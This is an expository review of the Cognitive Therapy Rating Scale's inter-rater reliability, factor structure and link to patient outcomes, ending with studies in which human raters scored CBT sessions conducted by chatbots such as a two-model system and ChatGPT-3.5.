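The usual measure of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation (ICC). When several raters score the same sessions, the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the sessions rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means a score depends almost entirely on who gave it.

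An ordinary correlation is less suitable because it doesn't reflect consistent differences in strictness. If one rater gives three sessions 30, 40 and 50, and another gives them 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is 1 because the second rater's scores are always 10 points higher. But the raters disagree about whether the first session passes. The ICC, calculated by the one-way method that Affrunti and Creed used, is only 0.60.

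An ICC can describe the scores of a single rater or the average of several, and the average is always more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* (Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues, 2022) reports both for a four-item version of the British scale. Three of the four coders scored each of 50 session samples. The ICC for total scores was 0.76 for a single coder and 0.90 for the average of three. Alfonsson and colleagues call an ICC below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and anything higher excellent. The same ratings can therefore fall near the bottom or at the top of the "good" range, depending on which figure a paper quotes. The single-rater figure matters most in practice because most sessions get only one rater, and no session in Goldberg and colleagues' data had more than one.

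### How well do raters agree?

Published reliability figures for the CTRS total vary widely. *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?* (Kühne, Meister and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 review by Muse and McManus in which ICCs ranged from 0.01, practically no agreement, to 0.94. Vallis, Shaw and Dobson's 1986 study of the scale found 0.59. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* reports 0.61 from an early check on the Beck Community Initiative, in which all of its training consultants scored the same 15 sessions. Creed and colleagues reported 0.84 for the same initiative in 2016, and Affrunti and Creed later found 0.89 on 45 sessions.

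Kühne and colleagues themselves combined 20 studies with 1,272 recordings and got an average of 0.82.

| Source | Who did the rating | ICC for sessions (total score) |
|---|---|---|
| Vallis and colleagues, 1986 | Cognitive therapy experts | 0.59 |
| *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* | Beck Initiative consultants | 0.61 |
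| Creed and colleagues, 2016 | Beck Initiative experts | 0.84 |
| Affrunti and Creed | Beck Initiative experts | 0.89 |
| Kühne and colleagues | Various, using several scales | 0.82 (average) |

The average of 0.82 is less informative than it looks. The individual results ranged from 0.42 to 0.97, and Kühne and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the variation between them reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Only about half of the publications they reviewed used the CTRS or a scale based on it, and some of the others dealt with entirely different therapies. Many of the ICCs were for the average of two raters' scores. If all of them had been, 0.82 would correspond to about 0.69 for a single rater. When a study reported several figures, Kühne and colleagues preferred the one for expert raters, which probably raised the average further. They also left out studies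 with simulated patients, although researchers most often test chatbots on simulated patients.

The Beck Initiative consultants agreed on whether the total score reached the cut-off of 40 in 14 of 15 sessions (93%), which is much better agreement than one would expect from their ICC of 0.61. But this percentage depends heavily on which sessions are rated. Two raters who give a session 15 and 30 disagree badly about its quality but agree that it fails, so agreement on the cut-off would have been easy if most of the 15 sessions scored far from 40. Agreement is likely to be lower than 93% for sessions close to 40, which matter most for certification.

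### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Kühne and colleagues count only ten recordings in the reliability data from Vallis and colleagues. With so few, an ICC of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.9. Kühne and colleagues also list the ICC for this study as 0.77, not 0.59. Averaging two raters' scores would raise the ICC from 0.59 to about 0.74, so 0.77 may be the ICC for averaged scores.

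The reliability figure also depends on the choice of statistic. A year before the 0.59, the same three researchers had published a much higher figure. In *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy* (Dobson, Shaw and Vallis, 1985), four experienced raters scored 21 videotaped sessions, and there was significant agreement on every item. Kühne and colleagues report the study's "inter-rater correlation" for the total score as 0.94. If this was an ordinary correlation, it would not reflect differences in how strict the raters were.

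#### Expertise

The best evidence on rater expertise comes from a German study by Weck, Hilling and colleagues (2011), which Kühne and colleagues summarise. Two experts and two psychology undergraduates scored 30 sessions on a 14-item version of the scale. The ICC was 0.90 between the experts and 0.80 between the undergraduates, but only 0.68 between experts and undergraduates. The undergraduates agreed fairly well with each other but seem to have responded to different things than the experts did. High agreement among raters therefore doesn't show that they are measuring competence, since they may share a misunderstanding.

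Another study by Weck's group, however, used a scale for rating sessions that teach patients about their illness, and experts and novices agreed with each other as well as they did among themselves, with ICCs between 0.86 and 0.89. Teaching sessions may be easier to judge because raters have to infer less about what the patient is thinking.

Experts can also disagree about what happened in a session. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) asked experts to evaluate specific things that six therapists had done in a session. Experts who departed from the consensus on these behaviours also gave more discrepant competence scores. This suggests that some disagreement arises before scoring, when raters interpret the same behaviour differently. For example, one rater may see a question as guided discovery while another sees it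 as a disguised argument.

#### Training

Kühne and colleagues list a study of the British CTS-R in which pairs of supervisors scored 48 recordings. The correlation between their scores was 0.44 before training in the scale and 0.67 afterwards, so the supervisors' clinical experience alone had not given them a common standard. Across all 20 studies, however, the effect of rater training on agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), which is unsurprising with so few studies.

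#### How different the sessions are

The ICC also depends on how much the sessions differ in quality. Raters can easily agree that an excellent session is better than a terrible one, but they will often disagree about which of two average ones is better. A sample with a wide range of quality will therefore have a higher ICC, even if the raters are no more accurate.

We can estimate the size of this effect from Goldberg and colleagues' data. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was 11.1 points for all sessions together, 7.0 for those recorded before training and 8.9 for those at the six-month follow-up. If the ICC was 0.84 for the whole sample and raters made errors of the same size throughout, it would be about 0.60 among the sessions from before training and 0.75 among those at follow-up. Vallis and colleagues studied only nine therapists, who may have been more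 alike than hundreds of community clinicians at every stage of training, so their ICC of 0.59 may not mean that their raters were any worse.

The same effect makes it harder to say which items are difficult to rate. Young and Beck warn that raters have trouble agreeing on Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness. Affrunti and Creed's figures seem to support this, since Interpersonal Effectiveness had the lowest ICC, at 0.75, and Understanding and Guided Discovery tied for the next lowest, at 0.77. Homework had the highest, at 0.94, presumably because a rater can hear whether the therapist assigned any.

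But clinicians' scores for Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness also varied little. If we allow for that, the typical rater error comes to about 0.4 points on each, compared with about 0.7 on Agenda, which had a higher ICC of 0.81. Raters were apparently no less precise about warmth than about agendas. The ICCs for the two warmth items were lower because clinicians differed less on them, so rater error made up a larger share of the variation in scores.

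### How far off could a score of 40 be?

We can use the ICC and the standard deviation to estimate how far off a single total could be. The typical error is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of (1 − ICC), and about 95% of errors fall within 1.96 times that amount.

With Goldberg and colleagues' standard deviation of 11.1 and an ICC of 0.84, the typical error is 11.1 × √0.16, or 4.4 points, which gives a margin of about ±9 points. With an ICC of 0.59, the typical error is 11.1 × √0.41, or 7.1 points, and the margin is about ±14 points.

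Suppose a therapist scores 40. The average score from a very large panel of similar raters for the same session might be anywhere from 31 to 49 with the more favourable ICC, and from 26 to 54 with the less favourable one. In Goldberg and colleagues' sample, the average for all sessions, including those from before training, was 31. So even with well-calibrated raters, a session that only just passes could be an ordinary one by a clinician who is still learning CBT.

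Averaging the scores of two independent raters reduces the margin of error from ±9 to about ±6, or from ±14 to about ±10. But this doubles the cost, and most programmes can barely afford one expert per session.

Scoring errors matter even more when therapists can try again. If a therapist's sessions all have a true score of 36 and the typical error is 4.4 points, each session has roughly an 18% chance of scoring 40 or more. If the therapist submits three, the chance that at least one reaches 40 is about 45%. A developer who showed only the best of several chatbot transcripts would benefit in the same way.

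Averages over many sessions are much more trustworthy, because random errors largely cancel out. Among Goldberg and colleagues' community clinicians, the average score rose from 19.9 before training to 38.8 at the six-month follow-up, based on 574 sessions. Rater error of a few points can't explain a 19-point rise. The 171 clinicians with scores at both points improved by about 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

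The average clinician still scored just below the cut-off after training, but Creed and colleagues found that 79.6% of clinicians in the initiative had reached it by their final assessment. The two results may come from different samples and time points, and repeated attempts could also have helped some clinicians reach the cut-off.

Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that all the raters share. If every rater scores five points too high, the average of a thousand sessions will still be five points too high.

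### Do the items measure eleven different things?

A therapist's eleven scores are useful as a profile only if raters can tell the skills apart. Researchers have investigated this with factor analysis, which groups items whose scores are correlated. If scores for Agenda, Homework and Pacing rise and fall together from session to session, mostly independently of the other scores, the analysis groups them under one factor, a hidden variable that could explain the correlation. Each item has a loading on each factor, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher loading means the item is more closely related to that factor.

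Three teams have tried this, and none found the division between Part I and Part II of the form.

| | Vallis and colleagues, 1986 | Affrunti and Creed | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 90 | 1,298 | 1,264 |
| Therapists | 9 | 355 | 413 |
| Factors | 2 | 2 for adult patients, 1 for children | 3 within therapists, 1 between therapists |
| Agenda, Pacing and Homework | Separate factor | With the CBT skills | Separate factor, with Feedback |
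| Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness and Collaboration | With the CBT skills | Separate factor | Separate factor |

(The last two rows show Affrunti and Creed's result for their whole sample and Goldberg and colleagues' result within therapists.)

Vallis and colleagues found one dominant factor, which they called overall cognitive therapy quality. It contained eight items and accounted for 64.8% of the variation in scores. The second factor, session structure, accounted for only 8.9%. Goldberg and colleagues criticize this analysis for treating the 90 sessions as independent, although only nine therapists conducted them.

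Affrunti and Creed tested this structure on their much larger sample, and it fitted poorly. They then derived a new structure from the data, one that separated the three relationship items from the other eight. Again, the first factor was by far the larger, accounting for 52.5% of the variation, compared with 6.8% for the second.

Goldberg and colleagues instead separated two questions that the other teams had combined. The first was which scores rise and fall together across the same therapist's sessions. They found three groups of items, for session structure, CBT skills and the relationship with the patient. A few items didn't fit into just one group. Guided Discovery loaded 0.41 on CBT skills and 0.29 on the relationship, which makes sense because the technique depends on the therapist not seeming to argue.

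When each therapist's scores were averaged across sessions, all eleven items loaded on a single factor. A therapist who was better than others at one thing tended to be better at everything, so the averages gave one overall ranking rather than separate rankings for warmth and technique.

The halo effect could produce a similar pattern, because if raters score every item from one overall impression, all the items will rise and fall together. The British scale has the same problem, and Alfonsson and colleagues write that nobody knows whether it comes from the scale, the raters or the nature of CBT competence. Goldberg and colleagues' three groups are some evidence against a pure halo effect. Each session had only one rater, so scoring everything from a single impression should have produced one group. The raters evidently distinguished at least three things, though that is well short of the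 scale's eleven items.

These structures also need testing on new data. Affrunti and Creed developed and tested theirs on the same sessions, and Goldberg and colleagues had too few sessions to set some aside for testing. Both teams used data from the Beck Community Initiative, and Torrey Creed co-wrote both papers, so their agreement that the three relationship items belong together is not fully independent.

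### Is it the therapist or the session?

The ICCs above compare sessions. Goldberg and colleagues also calculated ICCs for therapists, which measure how much of the variation in scores lies between therapists rather than between sessions by the same therapist. Differences between therapists accounted for surprisingly little of the variation, 12% for the total score. For individual items, the range they give in the text is 8% (Strategy for Change) to 21% (Interpersonal Effectiveness), but their full results include a lower figure, 4% for Agenda.

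Goldberg and colleagues suggest that perhaps "some sessions, rather than some therapists, demonstrate competence". They offer several explanations. Therapists may sensibly adapt to what a patient needs that day, and a session may go worse with a hostile patient than with a cooperative one. Most therapists may also do most of what the scale measures at some point, so their average scores are similar.

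This means that a score from one session is a poor guide to a therapist's usual work. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how many sessions we would need. If *r* is the ICC for therapists and *k* is the number of sessions, the reliability of a therapist's average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For Interpersonal Effectiveness, *r* is 0.21, so three sessions give a reliability of 0.63 / 1.42, or about 0.44. Reaching 0.80, a common standard, takes 16 sessions. For Strategy for Change, where *r* is 0.08, it takes 46 sessions.

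| Score | Share of variation between therapists | Sessions needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 21% | 16 |
| Guided Discovery | 13% | 27 |
| Total score | 12% | 30 |
| Strategy for Change | 8% | 46 |
| Agenda | 4% | 96 |

The therapists in this sample averaged about three scored sessions each, which gives the total score a reliability of only 0.29.

These numbers are probably too pessimistic, because the sessions came from every stage of training. If a clinician scored 20 before the workshop and 39 afterwards, the gain would count as variation within that therapist, even though it came from training rather than from different patients or good and bad days. This makes the share of variation between therapists look smaller. The average scores at different stages suggest that training accounts for at least a third of the variation in total scores.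 Excluding this variation would raise the therapists' share from 12% to roughly 19% and reduce the number of sessions needed from 30 to about 18.

Affrunti and Creed excluded recordings from before training, but found that differences between therapists accounted for an even smaller share of the variation in scores, only 2%. Kühne and colleagues, however, cite a study of cognitive therapy for cocaine dependence in which four sessions with each of three patients were enough for a reliable score on a different scale. Even those 12 sessions are far more than the single recording a therapist typically submits for certification.

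Collecting that many sessions is much easier with a chatbot, which can hold dozens of conversations with simulated patients in a day, but an expert would still need many hours to score them.

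## Do patients improve more when their therapist scores higher?

Patients whose therapists score higher on competence tend to improve slightly more, but several studies have found no link. Researchers test for one by comparing competence scores with a separate measure of symptoms, and they usually report a correlation, *r*.

All of this evidence is observational. Researchers measured therapists' competence but did not vary it, so even a strong correlation would not prove that competence caused the improvement.

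### Studies that used the CTRS itself

The US National Institute of Mental Health's depression trial provided an early test of whether the CTRS predicts recovery. Therapists at three sites offered outpatients with major depression 20 sessions over 16 weeks. Shaw and colleagues found some link between competence and reduced symptoms when they controlled for adherence and general supportive skills.

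The therapist's ability to structure the treatment was the part of competence most closely related to recovery. This ability probably corresponds to the Agenda, Pacing and Homework items, which formed a separate factor in the 1986 analysis by Vallis, Shaw and Dobson. These are only three of the eleven items, so the total score may be less closely related to recovery than structure is.

Kazantzis, Clayton and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Therapy Scale and Cognitive Therapy Scale-Revised*, scored 94 sessions from a completed trial on both the CTRS and the British CTS-R. The 50 patients had averaged almost six episodes of depression. The observers didn't know how a patient had fared or which session they were watching, and the analysis controlled for how depressed patients were at the start and for the alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist.

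The two scales gave the same result. Higher scores early in treatment predicted a greater fall in symptoms by the end, but scores late in treatment did not. Early scores no longer predicted improvement at the 12- and 24-month follow-ups.

The timing makes it less likely that therapists simply looked more skilful with patients who were already recovering. If they had, the late scores should have predicted the outcome at least as well as the early ones. However, 50 patients are too few to rule this out.

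### Pooling the studies

Meta-analyses combine many small studies, but most of those studies did not use the CTRS, and many were not about CBT. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 32 results for adherence and 17 for competence. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. The results varied a lot between studies, and competence correlated more strongly with outcome in studies of depression.

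Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, repeated the analysis with 62 studies. Adherence again had no significant link with outcome (*r* = 0.06), but competence did this time (*r* = 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26). The table gives their main results for competence. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in outcomes associated with differences in competence.

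| Competence ratings | Samples | *r* | Share of variation in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conventional analyses | 32 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Cognitive therapy | 4 | 0.37 | 14% |
| CBT | 13 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Anxiety disorders | 5 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Depression | 10 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Substance use | 4 | −0.11 | 1%, in the wrong direction |
| Multilevel analyses | 7 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The figures for cognitive therapy and depression are the most relevant to the CTRS, because the scale comes from cognitive therapy for depression, and they are also among the highest. A 2014 meta-analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller, Kuhr and Bechdolf, which included only seven studies of CBT, found similar correlations of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. But the estimate for cognitive therapy comes from four samples, and its confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.55.

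The multilevel analyses in the last row found almost no link between competence and outcome. Patients who share a therapist tend to have similar outcomes, and a multilevel analysis allows for this instead of treating every patient as independent. Power and colleagues consider such analyses better designed. But the seven samples had only 517 patients in total, and only two of the samples received CBT. The confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.21, includes the 0.17 from the conventional analyses, so the two results don't really conflict.

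Power and colleagues also pooled studies of "integrity", which combines adherence, competence and keeping the treatment distinct from others, and found a statistically significant multilevel correlation of 0.23. This result has little bearing on the CTRS because it comes from three samples, two of which received motivational therapies for substance use.

This last result is fragile. An earlier version of the review, in Power's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Therapist Competence and Patient Outcome*, gives the same correlation of 0.23 from the same number of samples and patients, but with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.59, which includes zero. The published interval runs from 0.01 to 0.43. The thesis's other figures are close to the published ones, at 0.08 for adherence, 0.16 for competence and −0.01 for competence in multilevel analyses. In both versions,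 adherence has no demonstrable link with outcome.

*Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found that children and adolescents improved slightly more when their therapists adhered more closely to the treatment, but the correlation was only about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in outcomes.

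### Other scales, opposite results

The strongest link comes from *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, a study by Ginzburg and colleagues of 34 patients and 10 therapists in a German trial. It used a 16-item adaptation of the CTRS, with items reworded or added for this treatment, such as whether the therapist dealt with patients' habit of watching themselves anxiously in company. Two raters scored each of two sessions per patient, and other assessors judged how much the patient had improved.

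The statistical model explained 48% of the variation in improvement, and competence was the only significant predictor. It explained 20% on a second measure, a questionnaire about fear and avoidance of social situations. Both figures are far higher than any in the meta-analyses, and Power and colleagues did not include this study. With so few patients, the true figure could be much lower, but the result is hard to dismiss as noise.

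Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, found no link between therapists' scores and patients' improvement at two outpatient clinics in Stockholm. Each of 29 therapists conducted a 45-minute session with an actor playing a patient with panic attacks and depression, and raters scored it on the CTS-R. The average was 40.5 out of 72, and 76% reached the pass mark of 36. To measure adherence, the researchers wrote their own scale. Patients and therapists completed it after treatment, and observers used it to rate the fifth session.

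Twenty-three of these therapists later treated 85 real patients for depression or anxiety disorders. The patients improved substantially, by 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations depending on the measure, but those with more competent therapists did not improve more. Adherence also made no meaningful difference.

Bergvall and colleagues warn that they had too few therapists and patients to detect or rule out a link reliably. They also measured competence indirectly, using role-plays with an actor. They cite two studies that found only a weak association between scores in role-plays and in real sessions, so a therapist who did well with the actor may have done less well with the patients whose recovery the study measured.

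Two other studies that used different scales also found no overall link. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence*, competence scores did not predict later anxiety or depression. The second half of Power's thesis examined guided self-help for anxiety, a brief treatment in which a practitioner helps the patient work through written material. That study was also too small to be conclusive.

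### How much is a correlation of 0.17?

Suppose we divide therapists into a more competent half and a less competent half. If competence and improvement both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 55% of the more competent therapists' patients improve more than the typical patient, compared with 45% of the less competent therapists' patients. With the correlation of 0.37 for cognitive therapy, the figures are about 62% and 38%.

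A correlation of 0.17 means a therapist who scores one standard deviation higher has patients who do 0.17 standard deviations better. One standard deviation on the CTRS was 11 points in Goldberg and colleagues' American sample. Bergvall and colleagues' Swedish study used a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, and one standard deviation on it was about 5.7 points after treatment. If those spreads are typical, patients whose therapist scores 11 points higher on the CTRS score about one point lower on the depression questionnaire. Patients in the Swedish study improved by almost six points on average.

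Few things about a therapist predict recovery much better than competence does. Power and colleagues cite estimates that the alliance explains 7.7% of the variation in outcomes and empathy 7.8%. They also cite a review in which all differences between therapists together explained about 5%. If that is right, a therapist's usual level of competence can't explain more than 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. Competence with a particular patient could explain more, because the same therapist may do well with one patient and badly with another.

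### Why is the link so weak?

Unreliable ratings partly explain why the correlation is low, because random errors in a score weaken its correlation with anything else. To correct for this, we divide the correlation by the square root of the score's reliability. A correlation of 0.17 rises to 0.19 with the better reliability figure for a single CTRS rater (0.84), and to 0.22 with the worse one (0.59). Disagreement between raters therefore lowers the correlation only slightly.

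Rating too few sessions may hide more of the link between competence and improvement. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, ratings of three sessions measured a therapist's usual competence with a reliability of only 0.29, and correcting for that would raise the correlation from 0.17 to 0.32. That correction is probably too large, because most researchers score sessions with the same patients whose recovery they measure. Better measurement also doesn't guarantee a link, since in Power's study of guided self-help raters agreed very closely but competence still didn't predict improvement.

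Another explanation is that therapists in trials are too much alike. Researchers select, train and supervise them, so there may be no really bad therapists to compare with the good ones. Power and colleagues therefore suggest that the link could be stronger in routine care. If trial therapists vary half as much as therapists in general, a correlation of 0.17 among them would correspond to about 0.33 among all therapists.

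The studies give only mixed support to the idea that patients improve more when their therapist scores higher. The Stockholm study took place in routine care, but it was a weak test because its scores varied by only about half a point per item, roughly half the spread among Goldberg and colleagues' community clinicians. A range that narrow can weaken the link between scores and recovery. But competence scores in the social anxiety trial varied just as little and still strongly predicted recovery.

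Better evidence for a link between competence and outcome comes from therapists at the extremes. Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015), in *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT*, found no steady increase in recovery as competence rose. But *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, which summarises their results, reports that patients of the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and patients of the least competent 10% had the worst. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that differences in skill may hardly matter within a wide range of "good enough". If so, a study with few very good or very bad therapists would find no link.

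Difficult patients could distort the link between scores and improvement in either direction. A hostile patient may make a therapist look clumsy and also recover poorly, which would create a correlation even if skill had no effect. But therapists may work harder and more skilfully with patients who are doing badly, which would hide a real benefit. Young and Beck's instruction to allow for difficulty could also hide a benefit, by raising the scores of therapists whose patients were unlikely to recover.

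Ginzburg and colleagues had their raters score how difficult each patient was, and difficulty did not explain the link between competence and recovery. Taking difficulty into account made little difference in the Norwegian study either. Neither study supports the idea that differences in patient difficulty obscure a strong link, though Ginzburg's German study could hardly have detected this because almost all of its patients were easy, with an average difficulty of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 6.

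The alliance raises a similar problem. In Power and colleagues' review, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.19 in samples where researchers had not controlled for the alliance and −0.01 in the four where they had, although this difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps likeable patients get on well with their therapists, bring out the therapists' best work and would recover anyway. But skilful therapy may also help patients partly by improving the alliance, in which case controlling for the alliance removes some of the benefit of skill. Competence and the alliance are especially hard to separate with the CTRS because it gives points for collaboration and warmth.

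Finally, the skills may matter less than CBT's developers thought. Webb and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results, but warn that the studies differ too much for the average to mean much. The explanation is quite plausible for adherence, since neither of the two large reviews of adult therapy found a link with outcomes. For competence, the results for depression and cognitive therapy make it hard to believe skill is irrelevant. It seems more likely that some skills matter and that a total score mixes them with others that don't.

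### Does the scale measure the right skills?

Fairburn and Cooper (2011) object more fundamentally, in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, that nobody has established that scales like the CTRS and CTS-R measure what they are meant to, or that their pass marks identify sessions good enough to help patients. If Fairburn and Cooper are right, we can learn little about competence from a weak correlation between scores and recovery, because the scores may not reflect competence.

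Fairburn and Cooper have doubts because both scales mostly cover features common to nearly all CBT, such as setting homework, and leave out the procedures for particular disorders that are supposed to produce most of the benefit. They conclude that the scales measure a CBT "style" of conducting treatment. For example, a therapist could treat panic attacks with a clear agenda, good questions and well-planned homework, but never get the patient to face the sensations they fear.

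The social anxiety study fits this criticism well. Fairburn and Cooper had mentioned the German adaptation of the CTRS for social phobia as a step in the right direction, and a year later its scores were more strongly linked with recovery than those in any other study here. Four of the six items that predicted improvement were specific to that treatment. The other two were versions of Pacing and Interpersonal Effectiveness, so general skills seem to matter too. Nobody in that study scored the same sessions on the ordinary CTRS, so we can't tell whether the ordinary scale would have predicted recovery less well.

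Fairburn and Cooper also criticise how people use the scales. Therapists often choose which sessions to submit, and the rater may be a supervisor who already has an opinion of them. But they don't propose judging therapists by their patients' recovery. They point to cardiac surgeons, whose patients' death rates differ mainly because some surgeons operate on more high-risk patients. A therapist with a handful of severely ill patients could look incompetent for the same reason.

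The usual reply is that fidelity is worth measuring even if it doesn't predict recovery. If a trial found that CBT worked no better than a waiting list, nobody could tell without recordings and ratings whether CBT had failed or the therapists had delivered something else. Fairburn and Cooper themselves consider competent delivery essential for drawing firm conclusions from a trial.

This reply is partly convincing. A rater can confirm that a session contained an agenda, guided discovery and homework without evidence that any of them helps, but knowing what treatment someone received can't justify a pass mark.

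We can therefore learn quite a lot about a session from a CTRS total of 50, but little about whether the patient will get better. This holds for any therapist, human or not. A clinic that wants to know whether its therapists help people has to measure symptoms before and after treatment and compare similar patients. A chatbot's developer has even more reason to do so, because the weak evidence linking these scores to recovery comes entirely from human therapists.

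## How have chatbots scored when people did the rating?

A chatbot that held CBT sessions with 65 university students averaged 38.1 points out of 66 on the CTRS, just under the cut-off of 40. Human therapists in earlier studies averaged 40.3. Dolan reports these scores from Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues' (2026) *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. In other studies with human raters, chatbots did clearly worse than a psychiatrist, better than licensed therapists, and sometimes better and sometimes worse than trained laypeople. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the chatbots were compared with very different people, and some of the comparisons depended on a single session or on one rater's idea of good therapy.

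### One session each with 65 students

The students were mildly to moderately distressed by problems such as presentation anxiety, worrying or perfectionism. The researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder because language models sometimes respond unpredictably. Each student came in for one 30-minute session and exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot, according to Dolan.

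The chatbot ran on local computers and consisted of two language models. One wrote the replies. The other tracked the time and the conversation in the background and signaled when the first should move on. It steered the session from building a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention and a polite ending. The scores therefore apply to the whole system. The background model handled some of what the Pacing item measures, and the chatbot might have scored lower without it.

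Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts. The chatbot scored 40 or higher in 30 of its 65 sessions, or 46%. Arthur Herbener, the lead researcher, told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions.

We can estimate this variation from the published effect size. The abstract gives the gap between the chatbot and the human therapists as *d* = −0.296, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap was 2.2 points, so the standard deviation was about 7.4 points. That is not much less than the 8.9 points among the hundreds of community clinicians in Goldberg and colleagues' study at the six-month follow-up.

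Some of this variation must be rating error. If the graduate students were as consistent as the better CTRS raters, with a typical error of 4.4 points, error would account for about a third of the variance in the chatbot's scores. If their typical error was 7.1 points, error would account for nearly all of the variance, and the chatbot's performance might have varied much less than its scores did.

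Dolan describes the 38.1 as an "adjusted" score without explaining the adjustment. It may account for parts of the scale that don't apply to a one-off session, which has no earlier homework to review. If the raters had left out Homework and the chatbot had averaged a total of 34.6 on the other ten items, multiplying by 11/10 would give 38.1, comparable with scores on the full scale. But this would assume that the chatbot was as good at homework as at everything else, which is generous, because Homework was the community clinicians' worst item.

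The sessions also lasted only thirty minutes, which is short for CBT and makes it harder to do everything on the form. But the students had mild problems and had agreed to take part in a study, so they were probably easier to work with than most patients.

### Which human therapists?

Herbener and colleagues had no human therapists treat these students. They compared the chatbot with the average from a meta-analysis of 18 earlier studies, 17 of which went into the overall comparison. They also compared it separately with the studies they judged to be of high and of medium methodological quality, and the conclusion changed each time.

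| Human studies | Number | *d* for the chatbot | Approximate human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 | 40.3 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 | 38.7 |
| Medium quality | 5 | 0.52 | 34.3 |
| Remaining studies | 6 | about −1.2 | about 47 |

The first three values of *d* are from Herbener and colleagues. Except for the overall average of 40.3, the other values in the table are estimates that use the standard deviation of 7.4 points and weight every study equally.

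The chatbot scored significantly lower than human therapists overall, about the same as those in the high-quality studies, and significantly higher than those in the medium-quality ones. It seems to have scored lower overall only because of the six remaining studies, which presumably had the weakest methods and in which therapists averaged around 47.

"High quality" here describes the studies, not the therapists. The therapists with the highest scores were apparently in the weakest studies, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot matched the best therapists. Weak studies may inflate scores, for example by letting therapists choose which recording to submit or by using raters who know them. In that case it makes sense to leave those studies out, and the chatbot did about as well as people. But the weak studies may instead have happened to include better therapists, such as experienced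 specialists rather than trainees. Leaving those studies out would then make human therapists look worse than they are.

The published *p*-values also make the overall gap look more certain than it is. They match the result of comparing the chatbot's 65 scores with a fixed number, as if the human average were known exactly. But that average comes from 17 studies with very different results. Going by the rough figures in the table, it could easily be off by 2.5 points in either direction, which is more than the 2.2-point gap.

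The chatbot's score did not differ significantly from those in the high-quality studies, but this doesn't show that they are equal. Even if we treat the average of those studies as exact, the chatbot could be about two points worse or one point better.

The chatbot would have looked excellent compared with Goldberg and colleagues' clinicians before their CBT training, when they averaged about 20, but ordinary compared with the same clinicians six months later. The relevant benchmark depends on what care a person could otherwise get. The lower score is the right comparison if the alternative is a counsellor with no CBT training, but the chatbot has to score above 38 if the alternative is a certified CBT therapist.

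Herbener warned Dolan that similar scores do not make chatbots and human therapists "equally competent in an absolute sense". The therapists in the earlier studies may have had patients with different or more severe problems, and the raters in those studies may have had different standards for what deserves a 4.

### Good at warmth, weaker at CBT

The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, including collaboration, but worse on the skills specific to CBT. According to Dolan, it had trouble finding key beliefs, guiding discovery, and fitting the strategy to the individual.

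Affrunti and Creed's clinicians had the same strengths and weaknesses, and the chatbot's profile seems to be a more extreme version of theirs.

This doesn't show in the total score. Suppose a chatbot scores half a point higher than a typical therapist on each of the six general items and one point lower on each of the five CBT items. It gains three points and loses five, which leaves it two points behind, about the gap that Herbener and colleagues found. A clinic that looked only at the totals would think the two were nearly interchangeable, although the chatbot was considerably worse at the parts of the session specific to CBT.

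Herbener suggests that such chatbots show promise in adhering to the CBT protocol but may have trouble adapting to different people. That fits how the researchers built this one. A background model can prompt the chatbot when it is time for an intervention, but knowing the timing doesn't help the chatbot identify the belief behind a student's dread of giving presentations, such as the belief that any visible nervousness will disgust people.

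### Seventy-five raters and one transcript

Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5*, compared ChatGPT with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT. Each conducted one 45-minute session with a person role-playing the same patient. The psychiatrist typed in Zoom's chat window, without sound or video, so that both sessions produced a written transcript. The researchers invited 208 mental health professionals and trainees to score the two transcripts on the CTRS, and 75 finished.

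Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) adds that the raters didn't know an AI was involved. Some raters apparently suspected it, since they commented that the therapist sounded like an AI program.

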